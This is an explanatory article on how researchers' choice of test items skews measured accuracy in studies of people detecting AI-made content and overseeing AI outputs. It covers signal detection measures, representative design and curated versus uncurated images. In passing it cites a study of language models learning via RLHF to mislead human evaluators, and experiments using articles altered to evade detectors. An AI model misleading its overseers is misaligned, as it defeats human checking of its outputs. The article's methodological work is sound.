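# How the Choice of Test Items Biases Studies of Human Oversight of AI Outputs

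## What these studies measure and how item choice enters the result

Human oversight of AI means that people check an AI system's outputs and can reject or correct them. Researchers run experiments to find out how well people do this. Participants look at a set of outputs, such as images, essays or programs, and give a verdict on each. The researcher independently knows the correct classification of each output, called the ground truth, and counts how many verdicts match it. The outputs that participants see are the study's items, or stimuli.

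Results differ a great deal. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) reviews 30 studies of whether people can recognise AI-made content. It lists an accuracy of 28% for translations, from 20 raters, and 100% for poetry, from only two. Chance and differences between raters probably explain part of such a gap. The choice of items can explain another part, because the same raters can do well on one set and badly on another.

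### Detection tasks and oversight tasks

In a detection task, people judge whether a human or an AI made an item. Hack, Resnik and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence without consensus?*, ran one with eight urologists. They took the original abstracts of 15 published urology studies and added three AI-written abstracts of each study, one each from Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The urologists read all 60 abstracts without knowing the source and marked each one as human, AI or unsure. Excluding the few "unsure" answers, their judgments were correct 49.3% of the time for AI abstracts and 62.4% of the time for human ones.

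In an oversight task, people judge whether an AI output is correct or acceptable. They usually know that a model made it and must decide whether to rely on it, which is a different skill from recognising AI text. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew at least basic Python to complete six small programming tasks with a coding agent. The researchers controlled what the agent produced. In two tasks the code was correct, in two it failed the checks that participants had to run, and in two it passed those checks but contained a silent defect. For example, one billing function ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Participants found and repaired 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. They recognised four more but didn't manage to repair them. Counting every defect they recognised, repaired or not, would give about 45%.

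*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes the field's experiments on oversight as studies of "mostly artificial verification tasks", which makes it more important to know how researchers created or chose the items.

### Catch rate, false-alarm rate and accuracy

Two rates describe a judge's performance. The catch rate is the share of AI-made items (in detection) or flawed outputs (in oversight) that people flag. The false-alarm rate is the share of human-made items or sound outputs that they flag. The urologists' catch rate was 49.3%. They correctly identified 62.4% of the human abstracts, so their false-alarm rate was 37.6%.

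Published studies use different terms, and some report the share of errors that people miss instead of the share they catch. For example, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) uses "false positive rate" for the share of wrong answers that people approve. Its false positive rate of 41.0% is a catch rate of 59.0% in the terms used here.

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. It combines the two rates with the prevalence, the share of items that are AI-made or flawed:

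accuracy = prevalence × catch rate + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − false-alarm rate)

Neither rate means much alone, since a judge who flags everything has a catch rate of 100%. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that began with problems such as reading radar screens, offers a way to separate skill from readiness to flag. It assumes that every item gives the judge some impression of suspiciousness. Flawed items give stronger impressions on average, but the two bell curves overlap. The judge flags whatever exceeds a personal threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

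d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) = 0, z(0.84) ≈ 1 and z(0.16) ≈ −1. A d′ of zero means the judge cannot tell the two kinds of item apart. A negative c means the judge tends to flag items, and a positive c means the judge tends not to. Rates of exactly 0% or 100% make z infinite, so researchers apply a small correction to them.

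Two invented judges each see 100 flawed and 100 sound outputs. Judge A flags 80 of the flawed outputs and 20 of the sound ones. Judge B is more suspicious and flags 95 of the flawed outputs and 48 of the sound ones. The table compares them with the urologists and with two groups from *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), which asked people to pick out the 30 AI-generated articles in a set of 60.

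| Judges | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Accuracy at 50% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A (invented) | 80% | 20% | 1.7 | 0.0 | 80% |
| Judge B (invented) | 95% | 48% | 1.7 | −0.8 | 74% |
| Urologists, Hack and colleagues | 49.3% | 37.6% | 0.3 | 0.2 | 56% |
| Non-experts, Russell and colleagues | 56.7% | 51.7% | 0.1 | −0.1 | 53% |
| Frequent users of AI for writing, Russell and colleagues | 92.7% | 4.0% | 3.2 | 0.1 | 94% |

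The values of d′ and c for the real groups are calculated from each group's average rates; averaging each person's own values would give slightly different numbers. Judges A and B distinguish flawed items from sound ones equally well, and B is less accurate only because of the threshold. The non-experts caught more AI articles than the urologists did, but they flagged human articles almost as often as AI ones, so their d′ is lower.

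A skewed criterion can greatly reduce accuracy. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, compared AI models with 1,667 adults on the same pool of face portraits. Claude Fable 5 flagged all 132 AI portraits but also 22.7% of the real photographs. Its d′ was 3.4, against about 2.4 for adults in their twenties, but their accuracy was nearly the same (88.6% and 88.5%) when real and AI portraits counted equally.

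The distinction also matters for experiments on training. The intelligence analysts in *Generative AI Literacy Training* practised on 50 AI-generated images and only 7 real ones, which could have taught them just to answer "AI" more often. Their d′ rose by 0.36, while the shift in c was small and not statistically significant, so most of the gain came from getting better at telling AI-generated images from real ones.

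Although d′ removes the effect of the judge's threshold, it still depends on the items as well as the judge. The urologists recognised 40.0% of Claude's abstracts, 50.9% of Gemini's and 56.8% of GPT's. Against the same human abstracts, those rates give d′ values of 0.06, 0.34 and 0.49.

### The bias formula

Suppose that the judges get item i right with probability pᵢ. An item that fools most people has a pᵢ below one half. In the study, item i has a weight sᵢ, its share of all the judgments, and the average that comes out is Σ sᵢpᵢ. The conclusion, though, concerns the target population: the full set of outputs, with their real frequencies, that it is meant to cover. Item i has a weight tᵢ there, and the accuracy of interest is Σ tᵢpᵢ. Choosing those outputs and frequencies is the business of what psychologists call representative design. The bias is the difference between the two averages:

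bias = Σ (sᵢ − tᵢ) pᵢ

The sum runs over every item in either set, including all the outputs that never entered the study and so have sᵢ = 0.

The choice of items can greatly change measured accuracy. Suppose 80% of a model's outputs are easy to judge, with people right 90% of the time, and 20% are hard, with people right 50% of the time. True accuracy is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%. If a researcher who wants a challenging test uses 20% easy items and 80% hard ones, the same judges score 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 50% = 58%, a bias of −24 percentage points.

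There is a second way to write the formula. Let rᵢ = sᵢ/tᵢ, the factor by which the study over-represents item i. In the example rᵢ is 0.25 for easy items and 4 for hard ones. The average of rᵢ over the target population is always 1, provided that every study item belongs to that population. It follows that

bias = covariance of pᵢ and rᵢ over the target population = correlation × (standard deviation of rᵢ) × (standard deviation of pᵢ)

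In the example this is −1 × 1.5 × 0.16 = −0.24, as before. The same expression is known in survey statistics. *Can We Make Official Statistics with Self-Selection Web Surveys?* (Bethlehem, 2009) gives the bias of a survey that people choose to join as the covariance between their answers and their probability of taking part, divided by the average of that probability. Here, items take the place of people, and the researcher's choice of items takes the place of the decision to respond.

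If all items were equally hard, any selection would do, because pᵢ would not vary. If selection were unrelated to difficulty, the correlation would be zero. A reader therefore needs to know how much difficulty varies and whether the choice of items was related to it.

Test items can vary a lot in difficulty. In the coding study, participants resolved 8% of the silent defects in one task and 75% in the billing task. Using only defects like those in the harder task would have made people look nearly useless as overseers, while using only billing defects would have made them look rather good. Dissanayake and colleagues had not seen this difference in their pilot, and they limit their overall findings to the defects they sampled.

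The formula also works for each rate separately. For the catch rate, the sum covers only AI-made or flawed items. The urologists' catch rate of 49.3% weights the three models roughly equally. If 80% of the AI-written abstracts that journals receive came from Claude and 10% from each of the others, the same urologists would catch about 43%. If 80% came from GPT instead, they would catch about 55%.

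Studies of medical tests have the same problem, which is called spectrum bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that a study of only high-risk patients may give a different estimate of a test's accuracy from a study of only low-risk patients.

### Why more participants do not help

Adding participants improves the estimate of each pᵢ but doesn't change sᵢ or tᵢ. With ten thousand judges, the study in the example would still report 58%, with a narrower margin of error.

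Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues (2025), in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, analysed about 287,000 judgments by 12,500 players of an online game. Players were right 62% of the time, and with that many judgments, ordinary sampling error is a fraction of a percentage point. But the judgments covered only about 350 real photographs and 700 AI images. For each generator, the team tried to balance images with visible flaws against challenging ones, without fixed proportions. They wanted an "average" of what people see online, and they note that they could have cherry-picked images that fool most people. They also found few images that players consistently got wrong, so a fresh draw from the same pool would probably not change the 62% much. A different pool might, and adding more players would not show by how much.

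Opinion surveys give the clearest measurement of the effect because their results can sometimes be checked against an outside count. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with official records of first COVID-19 vaccine doses. The largest, run through Facebook with about 250,000 responses a week, was by April 2021 no more accurate than a simple random sample of fewer than ten people would be. By May it overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points. A carefully drawn panel of about 1,000 people tracked the official figure well.

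When two groups face the same items, the comparison between them is often more accurate than the measured level, but item choice can still bias it because the difference between the groups is also a weighted average over items. Suppose that training raises people from 90% to 98% on the easy items of the earlier example and does nothing for the hard ones. The true gain is 6.4 points, but the study with the reversed mix would find 1.6. The vaccine surveys had a similar weakness. Their errors grew from month to month, so the trend was wrong as well as the level.

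### How items get chosen

Researchers arrive at their items in four main ways.

- In a random draw, chance picks the items from a defined set, as when Wen and colleagues sampled 250 questions from each of two datasets; the expected bias is zero if that set is the target population.
- In curation, the researcher generates several outputs and keeps the most convincing; for *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), researchers screened AI videos for visual realism and then used pilot estimates of difficulty to help choose the final set.
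- A convenience sample consists of items that were easy to obtain, with no rule that ties them to the target population, so the bias can go either way.
- In adversarial selection, the researcher chooses or makes items because they defeat a judge, human or machine; Russell and colleagues did this in two of their five experiments, with articles altered to evade detection.

One study can combine several ways of choosing items. Hack and colleagues picked their 15 source studies by convenience from about 30 that the senior author had supplied. For the AI abstracts, they queried each model once per study and kept every output unedited. Curation of the outputs therefore did not affect their catch rates, but the choice of source studies may have.

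## Deciding which outputs the conclusion is about

Whether any of these ways of choosing items is biased depends on which outputs the conclusion is about. The researcher has to decide this before anyone can calculate the bias, because the formula uses the target weights, tᵢ. A claim such as "people can't recognise AI images any more" could refer to at least four populations.

### Four possible target populations

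The broadest set of outputs a study can draw conclusions about is everything a model produces. A developer who wants to know how many of a model's mistakes get past its users needs this set. To sample from it, the researcher draws prompts from real use, runs the model on them and keeps every output.

People who scroll through a social network see a different population of images from the one that models generate, because users often generate several images, delete the failures and post the one they like. The platform then shows some posts to millions of people and others to almost nobody, so researchers drawing conclusions about what people see should weight each image by its views.

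A determined deceiver, such as a fraudster with a fake identity photo, sends only fakes that are likely to work. The frequency of each kind of fake isn't stable, because the deceiver can see which ones fail and change them. A study of such fakes estimates something closer to a worst case than an average.

A reviewer's work queue contains whatever reaches a human after other checks. Code may have passed automated tests first, and a content moderator may see only the posts that users have reported.

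An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose people catch 95% of a model's images with obvious flaws, 70% of those with subtle flaws and 40% of those with no visible flaws. In the last row of the table, software has removed 90% of the obviously flawed images from the model's full output before the reviewer sees the rest.

| Target population | Obvious flaws | Subtle flaws | No visible flaws | True catch rate |
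|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the model produces | 60% | 30% | 10% | 82% |
| What users post | 20% | 40% | 40% | 63% |
| What a deceiver sends | 0% | 10% | 90% | 43% |
| What reaches the reviewer | 13% | 65% | 22% | 67% |

A study that draws images at random from the model's full output would report 82%. That figure is correct for the model as a whole, but it is 15 points too high for the reviewer's queue, 19 for posted images and 39 for the deceiver. A study that uses only images without visible flaws would report 40%, which is nearly right for the deceiver but 42 points too low for the model as a whole.

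A study also needs to specify which population of real photographs its false-alarm rate describes. People may rarely suspect an ordinary holiday snapshot but often suspect a heavily retouched advertisement, so the choice of real photographs matters as much as the choice of fakes.

The same test items can suit one conclusion better than another. The study by Hack and colleagues used unedited AI abstracts, which suit a conclusion about what three models return when someone asks for a urology abstract. They are less suited to a conclusion about the abstracts that journals receive, because an author may ask for several versions, pick one and rewrite half of it.

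A reader can check a published figure by comparing the claim in the abstract with the source of the items, which is usually described in the methods section. If the claim is about "AI-generated text" but the items came from one model and a handful of prompts, the researcher has not defined which outputs the conclusion is about.

### Brunswik's representative design

Psychologists argued about this problem long before anyone studied human oversight of AI. Brunswik (1956), in *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments*, accused the field of a double standard. Researchers treated their participants as a sample from a population and worried about how far the results would generalise to other people, but they generalised to other objects and situations from whatever test items they happened to use.

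Brunswik's remedy was representative design, in which the experimenter draws items at random from the population to which the conclusion will apply, or builds items that preserve its properties, including how often each feature occurs and which features occur together. The usual alternative, systematic design, varies a few features and holds the others constant, or combines them in every possible way. Some combinations may not occur in reality, and Brunswik compared experiments that use them to a "bearded lady at the fringes of reality". Systematic design can also remove real links between features. If an experimenter pairs polished and clumsy prose equally often with true and false claims, the items lose any link between style and truth that exists in a model's real output, and readers who normally use style as a clue look less able than they are.

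For a 1944 study of how people judge size, an experimenter followed a student through her daily routine over four weeks. At 180 random moments, the experimenter asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at, and then measured it. A comparable oversight study would interrupt programmers at random moments and ask for a verdict on the AI code on their screens. Determining the correct verdict for each piece of code would be much harder than measuring an object.

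Brunswik admitted that the method was "a formidable task in practice", and that even the 1944 study lacked a precisely defined population of objects. Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004) found in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* that later researchers who endorsed the method mostly did not carry it out. They reviewed 74 studies of human judgment from Brunswik's own tradition. In 42 of these, the researchers made up their cases, and 33 of the 42 combined features in the systematic way Brunswik had criticised, without screening out unrealistic combinations. Of the 32 studies with real cases, 12 used random sampling and another 12 gave no information about how cases were chosen.

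Dhami and colleagues found nine studies that compared people's judgments of representative and unrepresentative cases, and six reported differences. In one study, judges in San Diego set bail for invented defendants, and three features of the cases had a statistically significant influence on the amount. When researchers watched some of the same judges in real hearings, only one feature did. In another study, livestock experts seemed to use nine or more characteristics to rate pigs described on paper and fewer than three to rate pigs in photographs. But there were only eight photographs, so few characteristics could have reached significance. This evidence is too limited and inconsistent to show how much a study's design usually affects its results.

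### Two meanings of ecological validity

Critics of an unrealistic study often say that it lacks ecological validity. Today the term usually means how well a study's items and conditions match the setting it is meant to inform. Brunswik used it more narrowly, to mean how well a cue predicts what it indicates. Malformed hands have high ecological validity in this older sense if they reliably distinguish AI images from photographs. Dhami and colleagues regret the change of meaning.

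The newer meaning of ecological validity is broad enough that a study can satisfy one part and fail another. Professional reviewers may work with their usual software under real deadlines and still see errors in proportions they would never see in their jobs. The older meaning is useful for finding this kind of fault. If a researcher discards every image with malformed hands, that cue has no validity within the study, and participants who rely on it can't use a skill that may still work elsewhere. A claim of ecological validity is therefore of little use until the researcher says which features of the study match the real setting and how often errors and cues occur in each.

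### When the items are the treatment

Brunswik was concerned with generalisation, but Wells and Windschitl (1999) argue in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation* that failing to sample test items can also damage construct validity, which is whether a study has tested the thing named in its conclusion. If researchers show people one AI-written essay and one human essay, and people trust the human one more, the cause may be who wrote it, but it may also be the topic, the length or a good opening sentence. However many people read the essays, the study has a sample of only one essay per category.

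Research on child witnesses shows how this can produce conflicting findings. Some experiments had found that jurors believe children less than adults, some had found no difference, and others had found the reverse. Most used one child and one adult reading from a script. Wells and two colleagues then filmed 14 eight-year-olds, 14 twelve-year-olds and 14 adults. Credibility varied far more within each age group than between them, so an experiment with one witness of each age could easily have found either one more credible.

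Wells and Windschitl call the worst outcome a diametrical error, where a study shows a statistically significant difference in the opposite direction to the true one. They calculate that when two categories overlap by about half, picking one item from each at random puts them in the wrong order 10.7% of the time, rising to nearly 23% with 71% overlap. Adding participants makes this worse because it makes the misleading difference more likely to be significant.

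To see whether psychologists notice the problem, they emailed a description of a fictional study to students and staff at three universities. In it, a man and a woman asked 1,020 people for directions. The man got help 88% of the time and the woman 57%, and the researcher concluded that gender made the difference. One version of the description called them "the male accomplice" and "the female accomplice", and the other called them Frank Miller and Judy Tendore. Recipients were asked to point out any flaws in the method, and 226 people replied.

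| Respondents | Noticed the flaw, categories only | Noticed the flaw, with names |
|---|---|---|
| 106 undergraduates | 0% | 8% |
| 72 graduate students | under 10% | 46% |
| 48 faculty members | 8% | 63% |

The groups were small, but the effect on trained psychologists was large. Naming the two people made it obvious that they might differ in ways other than gender. A reader of AI studies can do the same by replacing "AI-generated text" with "these four answers from one chatbot" and checking whether the conclusion still sounds reasonable.

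Wells and Windschitl accept a single item if there is evidence or a good argument that it is typical of its category, or if items in the category hardly vary. Their objection also doesn't apply when every group in an experiment sees the same item and the researcher varies something else, such as the instructions.

### The overconfidence dispute

The best-known finding that may have resulted from item choice is that people are overconfident. Psychologists asked people questions with two possible answers, such as which of two cities is larger, then asked how sure they were. When people said they were 100% sure, they were right only about 80% of the time. By the 1980s many psychologists regarded overconfidence as a stable flaw in human reasoning, because warnings and rewards did little to reduce it.

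Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, proposed that the choice of questions made people look overconfident. In their theory, people who don't know an answer use a cue, and their confidence reflects how often that cue has worked. For example, someone in West Germany might assume that a city with a team in the top football league is larger than one without. Among cities of more than 100,000 people, this was right for 91% of the pairs to which it applied. If a person uses the cue and reports 91% confidence, their confidence will match their accuracy over a random set of such pairs. But quiz writers like surprising questions, and if they mostly choose pairs in which the smaller city has the team, the same person will look badly overconfident.

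To test this, they gave 80 students two sets of questions. The first contained 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study. The second used all 300 possible pairs of 25 cities drawn at random from the 65 West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. On the general-knowledge questions, the students were right 52.9% of the time and their average confidence was 66.7%, an overconfidence of 13.8 points. On the city pairs, they were right 71.7% of the time and their average confidence was 70.8%, so they were no longer overconfident.

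The random questions were also much easier, and overconfidence usually grows with difficulty, so difficulty rather than selection could explain why overconfidence disappeared. When Gigerenzer and colleagues picked out 50 of the city questions that matched the general-knowledge questions in difficulty, overconfidence came back. This shows that the topic was not the cause, but it can't separate the effect of selection from that of difficulty, because choosing questions for their difficulty is a form of selection.

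Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, addressed the objection by reviewing 130 data sets. Dhami and colleagues report that overconfidence was on average pronounced for selected questions and close to zero for representative ones, even after controlling for difficulty. Juslin and colleagues also argue that researchers had misread the link between difficulty and overconfidence, partly because the two measures are not independent. Overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy, so if accuracy is low by chance, the questions look harder and people look more overconfident.

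The result isn't perfectly clean. In a second experiment by Gigerenzer and colleagues, with 97 new students, overconfidence on random city pairs was 1.8 points with one response scale and 3.7 with another. The second figure is three standard errors above zero. On the selected questions it was 16.4 and 14.4 points. Item choice therefore seems to account for most of the effect in these experiments, though perhaps not all of it. (Hoffrage is an author of both the original paper and the 2004 review, so the review is not a disinterested verdict.)

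Random pairs of German cities represent a list of German cities, not the questions people have to answer in daily life, which nobody has listed. Someone who wants to know whether people are overconfident in general still has to say which questions count.

Gigerenzer and colleagues saw that a set of questions can be representative of one population but a selective sample of another. Their 50 general-knowledge questions were typical of quizzes but not of the world. The students seem to have known this, because when asked how many of the 50 they had answered correctly, they were off by only about one on average. On the random city pairs, they underestimated their score by about nine in every 50, presumably because they expected the usual number of trick questions.

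Item choice can also reverse the relationship between confidence and accuracy. Koriat (2018) examined 16 experiments with two-option questions. Confidence rose with accuracy across items that most people got right, but fell as accuracy rose across items that most people got wrong. A supervision scheme that sends only a reviewer's least confident verdicts for a second check could therefore work well on ordinary outputs and fail on outputs that a deceiver has chosen.

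People can be overconfident even when the test items are representative. In their theory, Gigerenzer and colleagues assume that people learned their cues in the environment the questions come from. AI models change quickly, so someone who learned to look for malformed hands may be confidently wrong about images from a newer model. A random sample of those images would correctly show overconfidence.

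### The case for internal validity instead

*Stimulus Sampling Reimagined* (Simonsohn, Montealegre and Evangelidis, 2025) argues that experimenters should choose items for internal validity, so that any effect arises for the hypothesised reason, rather than try to make them representative. *Stimulus Plots* (Simonsohn, 2025), a summary of the argument, says that five to ten items can be more than enough in many situations, that how researchers choose them is crucial, and that consistent results across items matter more than the average. The article therefore proposes a documented procedure for sampling from different categories of possible items and a plot of the results for each item.

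One of Simonsohn's examples is an experiment that used 20 pairs of short stories and found that people think it more acceptable to reveal someone's secret misdeed if the misdeed was intentional. The largest effect came from a pair in which a man cuts himself, on purpose in one story and while chopping vegetables in the other. Readers may have wanted to reveal the deliberate cutting so that he would get help, rather than to punish an intentional misdeed.

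Representative sampling would not necessarily remove this confound. If intentional acts differ from accidents in other ways in real life, a representative sample will contain those differences too. Brunswik proposed separating the causes afterwards with statistics, but this works only for differences that the researcher has thought of and measured, so the case for internal validity is strong on this point.

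Carefully chosen test items work well in studies that ask whether a treatment has an effect. Suppose researchers want to know whether a checklist helps reviewers find errors in AI-written code. They randomly assign reviewers to work with or without the checklist and give both groups the same programs. If the checklist helps with every kind of error, any mix of programs will show a benefit, though its size will depend on the mix. Choosing the programs carefully will also make it easier to see why the checklist helps.

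If a treatment helps with some items and hurts with others, the mix of items can determine whether its average effect is positive or negative. Suppose advice to "check the hands" raises the catch rate by 20 points for AI images with malformed hands and lowers it by 5 points for other AI images, because people stop looking elsewhere. In a study where half the AI images have malformed hands, the advice appears to raise the overall catch rate by 7.5 points. If only a tenth of the AI images that people see outside the study have them, the advice lowers it by 2.5 points. Checking whether the effect is consistent across items, as *Stimulus Sampling Reimagined* recommends, would reveal the conflict, but deciding whether to give the advice also requires knowing how common each kind of image is in the target population.

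The argument offers little help when the aim is to estimate a level of accuracy, such as the share of flawed programs that reviewers catch, because there is no hypothesised cause to isolate. That share is an average over a population, and ten carefully matched programs don't provide it unless someone knows how common each kind is. Most headline figures about human oversight are levels, so Brunswik's demand still applies to them.

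### Items that people bring themselves

Researchers can avoid choosing the test items themselves by studying items that people bring to one another. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now* (Elmas, 2026) does this with r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum where members post images, videos and audio clips and discuss whether they are real. In posts marked "guess", the poster knows the answer and challenges the others to work it out. A bot privately asks the poster for the answer and, after 12 hours, publishes a score summarizing the commenters' opinions.

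Elmas could compare the score with the answer for 285 posts. The community's overall verdict was right for 72.3% of them. The community correctly flagged 95 of 119 AI items (79.8%) and wrongly flagged 55 of 166 real ones (33.1%).

These items were filtered in several ways, even though no researcher picked them. People who want to challenge a forum look for AI images that seem real and real images that seem fake, which should make both kinds harder than usual. The forum's rules exclude memes and low-effort posts and require that an item could plausibly be either real or AI-made. Of 898 "guess" posts, only 329 had a confirmed answer, because most posters never replied to the bot. Elmas warns that those who did may have been unusually sure of their material. Other posts dropped out because they had too few comments for a score.

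The 285 posts are therefore a fair sample of something like the puzzles that forum members found worth posting and discussing. They are probably too hard to represent an ordinary social media feed, but the judges are enthusiasts who can read one another's arguments, so their accuracy may still be higher than that of ordinary users.

This also limits comparisons with other studies. Elmas compares the 72.3% with the 62% in the online game that Roca and colleagues analysed, and suggests that a self-selected community with discussion does better than people guessing alone. The two groups judged different items, so only a test on the same items could show whether this is true. Changes over time raise a similar problem. Over the year, the forum became more likely to call real items AI-made. This could be due to growing suspicion or, as Elmas acknowledges, to a change in what members chose to post.

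The forum also has "help" posts, in which people ask about content they are unsure of. These are closer to the situations in which someone needs to detect AI content, but nobody involved knows whether the content is AI-generated. Elmas tried to determine this from watermarks and sources that commenters had found, but gave up. Such evidence turned up mainly for the easy cases, and the comments that supplied it also influenced the verdict he wanted to test.

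## Picking the most convincing outputs

Researchers who curate their test items choose which outputs people see, much as members of r/RealOrAI choose which images to post. Curation lowers the catch rate because researchers discard the outputs that people would most easily recognise as AI-generated. Three teams have measured this effect by testing people on both curated and uncurated outputs.

### GPT-2 against professional poets

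Köbis and Mossink (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence versus Maya Angelou*, took poems by professional writers such as Angelou and Hermann Hesse and gave the first two lines of each to GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, which wrote several continuations. One group of judges saw each original poem paired with the continuation that the two researchers agreed was best, while the other group saw it paired with one drawn at random from the same continuations. Every judge read ten pairs, tried to pick out the human poem in each, and could earn €0.50 for a correct answer.

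The 185 judges were right in an average of 6.55 of ten pairs with the random poems and 5.37 with the hand-picked poems, where guessing would give 5. Picking the best poem lowered accuracy by 11.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 17 (calculated from the reported averages and standard deviations). This removed about three quarters of the judges' advantage over guessing.

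According to the paper's subtitle, people "cannot differentiate" AI-generated from human-written poetry. That holds only for the hand-picked poems, and the evidence for it is weak. A score of 5.37 narrowly missed statistical significance, and in a Bayesian analysis the data favoured guessing by a factor of only 1.8. One sentence in the results section swaps the labels of the two conditions, so that people seem to recognise the hand-picked poems and not the random ones. The averages, the abstract and the discussion all indicate the opposite.

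An earlier experiment in the same paper had no group of randomly selected poems. Thirty untrained people wrote poems, and the researchers generated competing poems with a smaller version of GPT-2, again choosing which ones to use. Judges were right 50.2% of the time. Both the curation and the entry rules may have contributed to this. GPT-2's poems had to show at least one poetic feature, such as rhyme or alliteration, while the human poems only had to avoid gibberish, plagiarism and appeals to the judge.

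Köbis and Mossink chose the best AI poems, not the ones that seemed most human. Their selection affected people's preferences as well as their accuracy. Another 384 people, asked which poem in each pair they liked more, preferred the human one in an average of 6.69 of ten pairs when the AI poem was random and 6.23 when it was hand-picked. A researcher who only wants good examples can therefore make a detection task harder without intending to.

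The gap between hand-picked and unselected poems may be smaller for newer models, whose average poem is more convincing. In 2024, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery found that people did no better than chance at telling uncurated ChatGPT 3.5 poems from poems written by humans.

### 450 images out of 3,000

In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) ran a far larger test with images of people. They collected 149 real photographs and used three image generators (Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion) to make more than 3,000 pictures of similar scenes. They kept 450 of the generated pictures that didn't look AI-generated at first glance. Visitors to a public website judged one image at a time and saw the correct answer after each verdict. The whole project had 50,444 participants, 37,568 of them in the main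 phase, which used the curated images.

Visitors recognised 76% of the AI images and 74% of the real photographs, which gives a false-alarm rate of 26% and a d′ of about 1.35.

The 76% catch rate reflects a further round of selection. Because the team wanted to study ambiguous images, they dropped every image that visitors had judged correctly more than 90% of the time. This removed 68 of the 450 AI images but only 4 of the 149 photographs. If visitors recognised the 68 dropped AI images 95% of the time on average, putting all the dropped images back would raise the catch rate to about 79% and hardly change the false-alarm rate.

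The first round of selection was far from perfect. The researchers had found all 450 images convincing, but before the team dropped any, the share of visitors who recognised an image ranged from 32% to 99%.

Accuracy also depended on the scene. Visitors recognised 72.7% of AI portraits, 77.2% of full-body pictures of one person, 76.2% of posed groups and 73.4% of candid groups. Kamali and colleagues conclude that complex scenes are easier to judge because they give a generator more chances to make a visible mistake. The averages fit this only partly, since candid groups were the most complex scenes but were almost as hard to judge as portraits. Curation may have obscured the pattern. The team found it difficult to generate anything other than portraits without obvious flaws, so discarding flawed images probably made the remaining group pictures look better than the ones a generator usually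 produces.

Viewing time made a larger difference. After the first five images, the website randomly limited how long each image stayed on the screen. Visitors recognised 72% of AI images after one second, 77% after five, 80% after ten and 82% after twenty. Their accuracy on real photographs stopped improving after about five seconds. Some AI images needed a careful look, and accuracy on one of them rose from 27% at one second to 70% at twenty.

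The share of AI images that fooled most viewers fell from 43% with one second of viewing to 17% with twenty. In the paper's discussion section, Kamali and colleagues apply the 17% to images from such generators in general, but they measured it on images they had selected. The share would almost certainly be smaller among uncurated images. Extra viewing time might also help less with those images, because people can notice a badly deformed hand in one second.

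### Running the prompts again

To measure how much their curation had mattered, Kamali and colleagues drew 39 of the curated AI images at random from bands of accuracy, so that the sample included both hard and easy ones. They reran each image's prompt at least 11 times with the same generator and kept every result. This produced 482 uncurated images, which 3,787 people judged alongside the same 149 photographs.

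People found 408 of the 482 reruns, just under 85%, easier to recognise than the curated original. The original was harder than the average of its reruns in 35 of the 39 cases, but harder than all of them in only 18, so another dozen attempts often produced something at least as convincing. In one example from Stable Diffusion, people recognised the curated image 37% of the time and its twelve reruns between 42% and 83% of the time, with a median of 59%.

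The gap between the curated images and their reruns depended heavily on how hard the curated image was.

| Accuracy on the curated image | How much higher accuracy was on the reruns |
|---|---|
| 30–50% | 31 points |
| 50–60% | 23 points |
| 60–70% | 11 points |
| 70–80% | 8 points |
| 80% or more | 4 points |

The 31 points overstate what curation usually achieves. An image can end up in the top row because its prompt tends to produce convincing pictures, because this particular picture came out unusually well, or both. Rerunning the prompt produces a new picture that usually won't benefit from the same luck, so its accuracy tends to move back towards the average, an effect called regression to the mean.

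Reruns of a hard-to-recognise image would be easier to recognise on average even if nobody had curated the images. Suppose people recognise a generator's images 75% of the time on average, and prompts account for half of the variation between images. If only 45% of people recognise an image, which is 30 points below the average, its reruns would average 15 points below, or 60%. If 90% of people recognise an image, its reruns would average 82.5%, so they would be harder to recognise than the original.

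In the real data, the reruns were still 4 points easier at the easy end, where regression to the mean works in the opposite direction, so curation had a genuine effect. Its usual size is the average over all the curated images in their true proportions. Visitors recognised 232 of the 450 images at least 80% of the time, and for images like these the gap was 4 points. If the gap for the other 218 averaged 15 points, the average over all 450 would be about 9. The average among the 39 sampled images seems to have been nearer 14, probably because sampling by bands overrepresented hard images.

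Curation can also hide differences between models. Visitors recognised 76% of the curated portraits from Midjourney, 74% of those from Stable Diffusion and 73% of those from Firefly, which makes the three look nearly equal. But the gap between curated images and reruns was 7.8 points for Midjourney, 16.9 for Stable Diffusion and 19.0 for Firefly. Stable Diffusion and Firefly apparently needed more curation to reach the same standard. These gaps cover all kinds of scene, not just portraits, and are rough because only 39 prompts were shared among the three generators.

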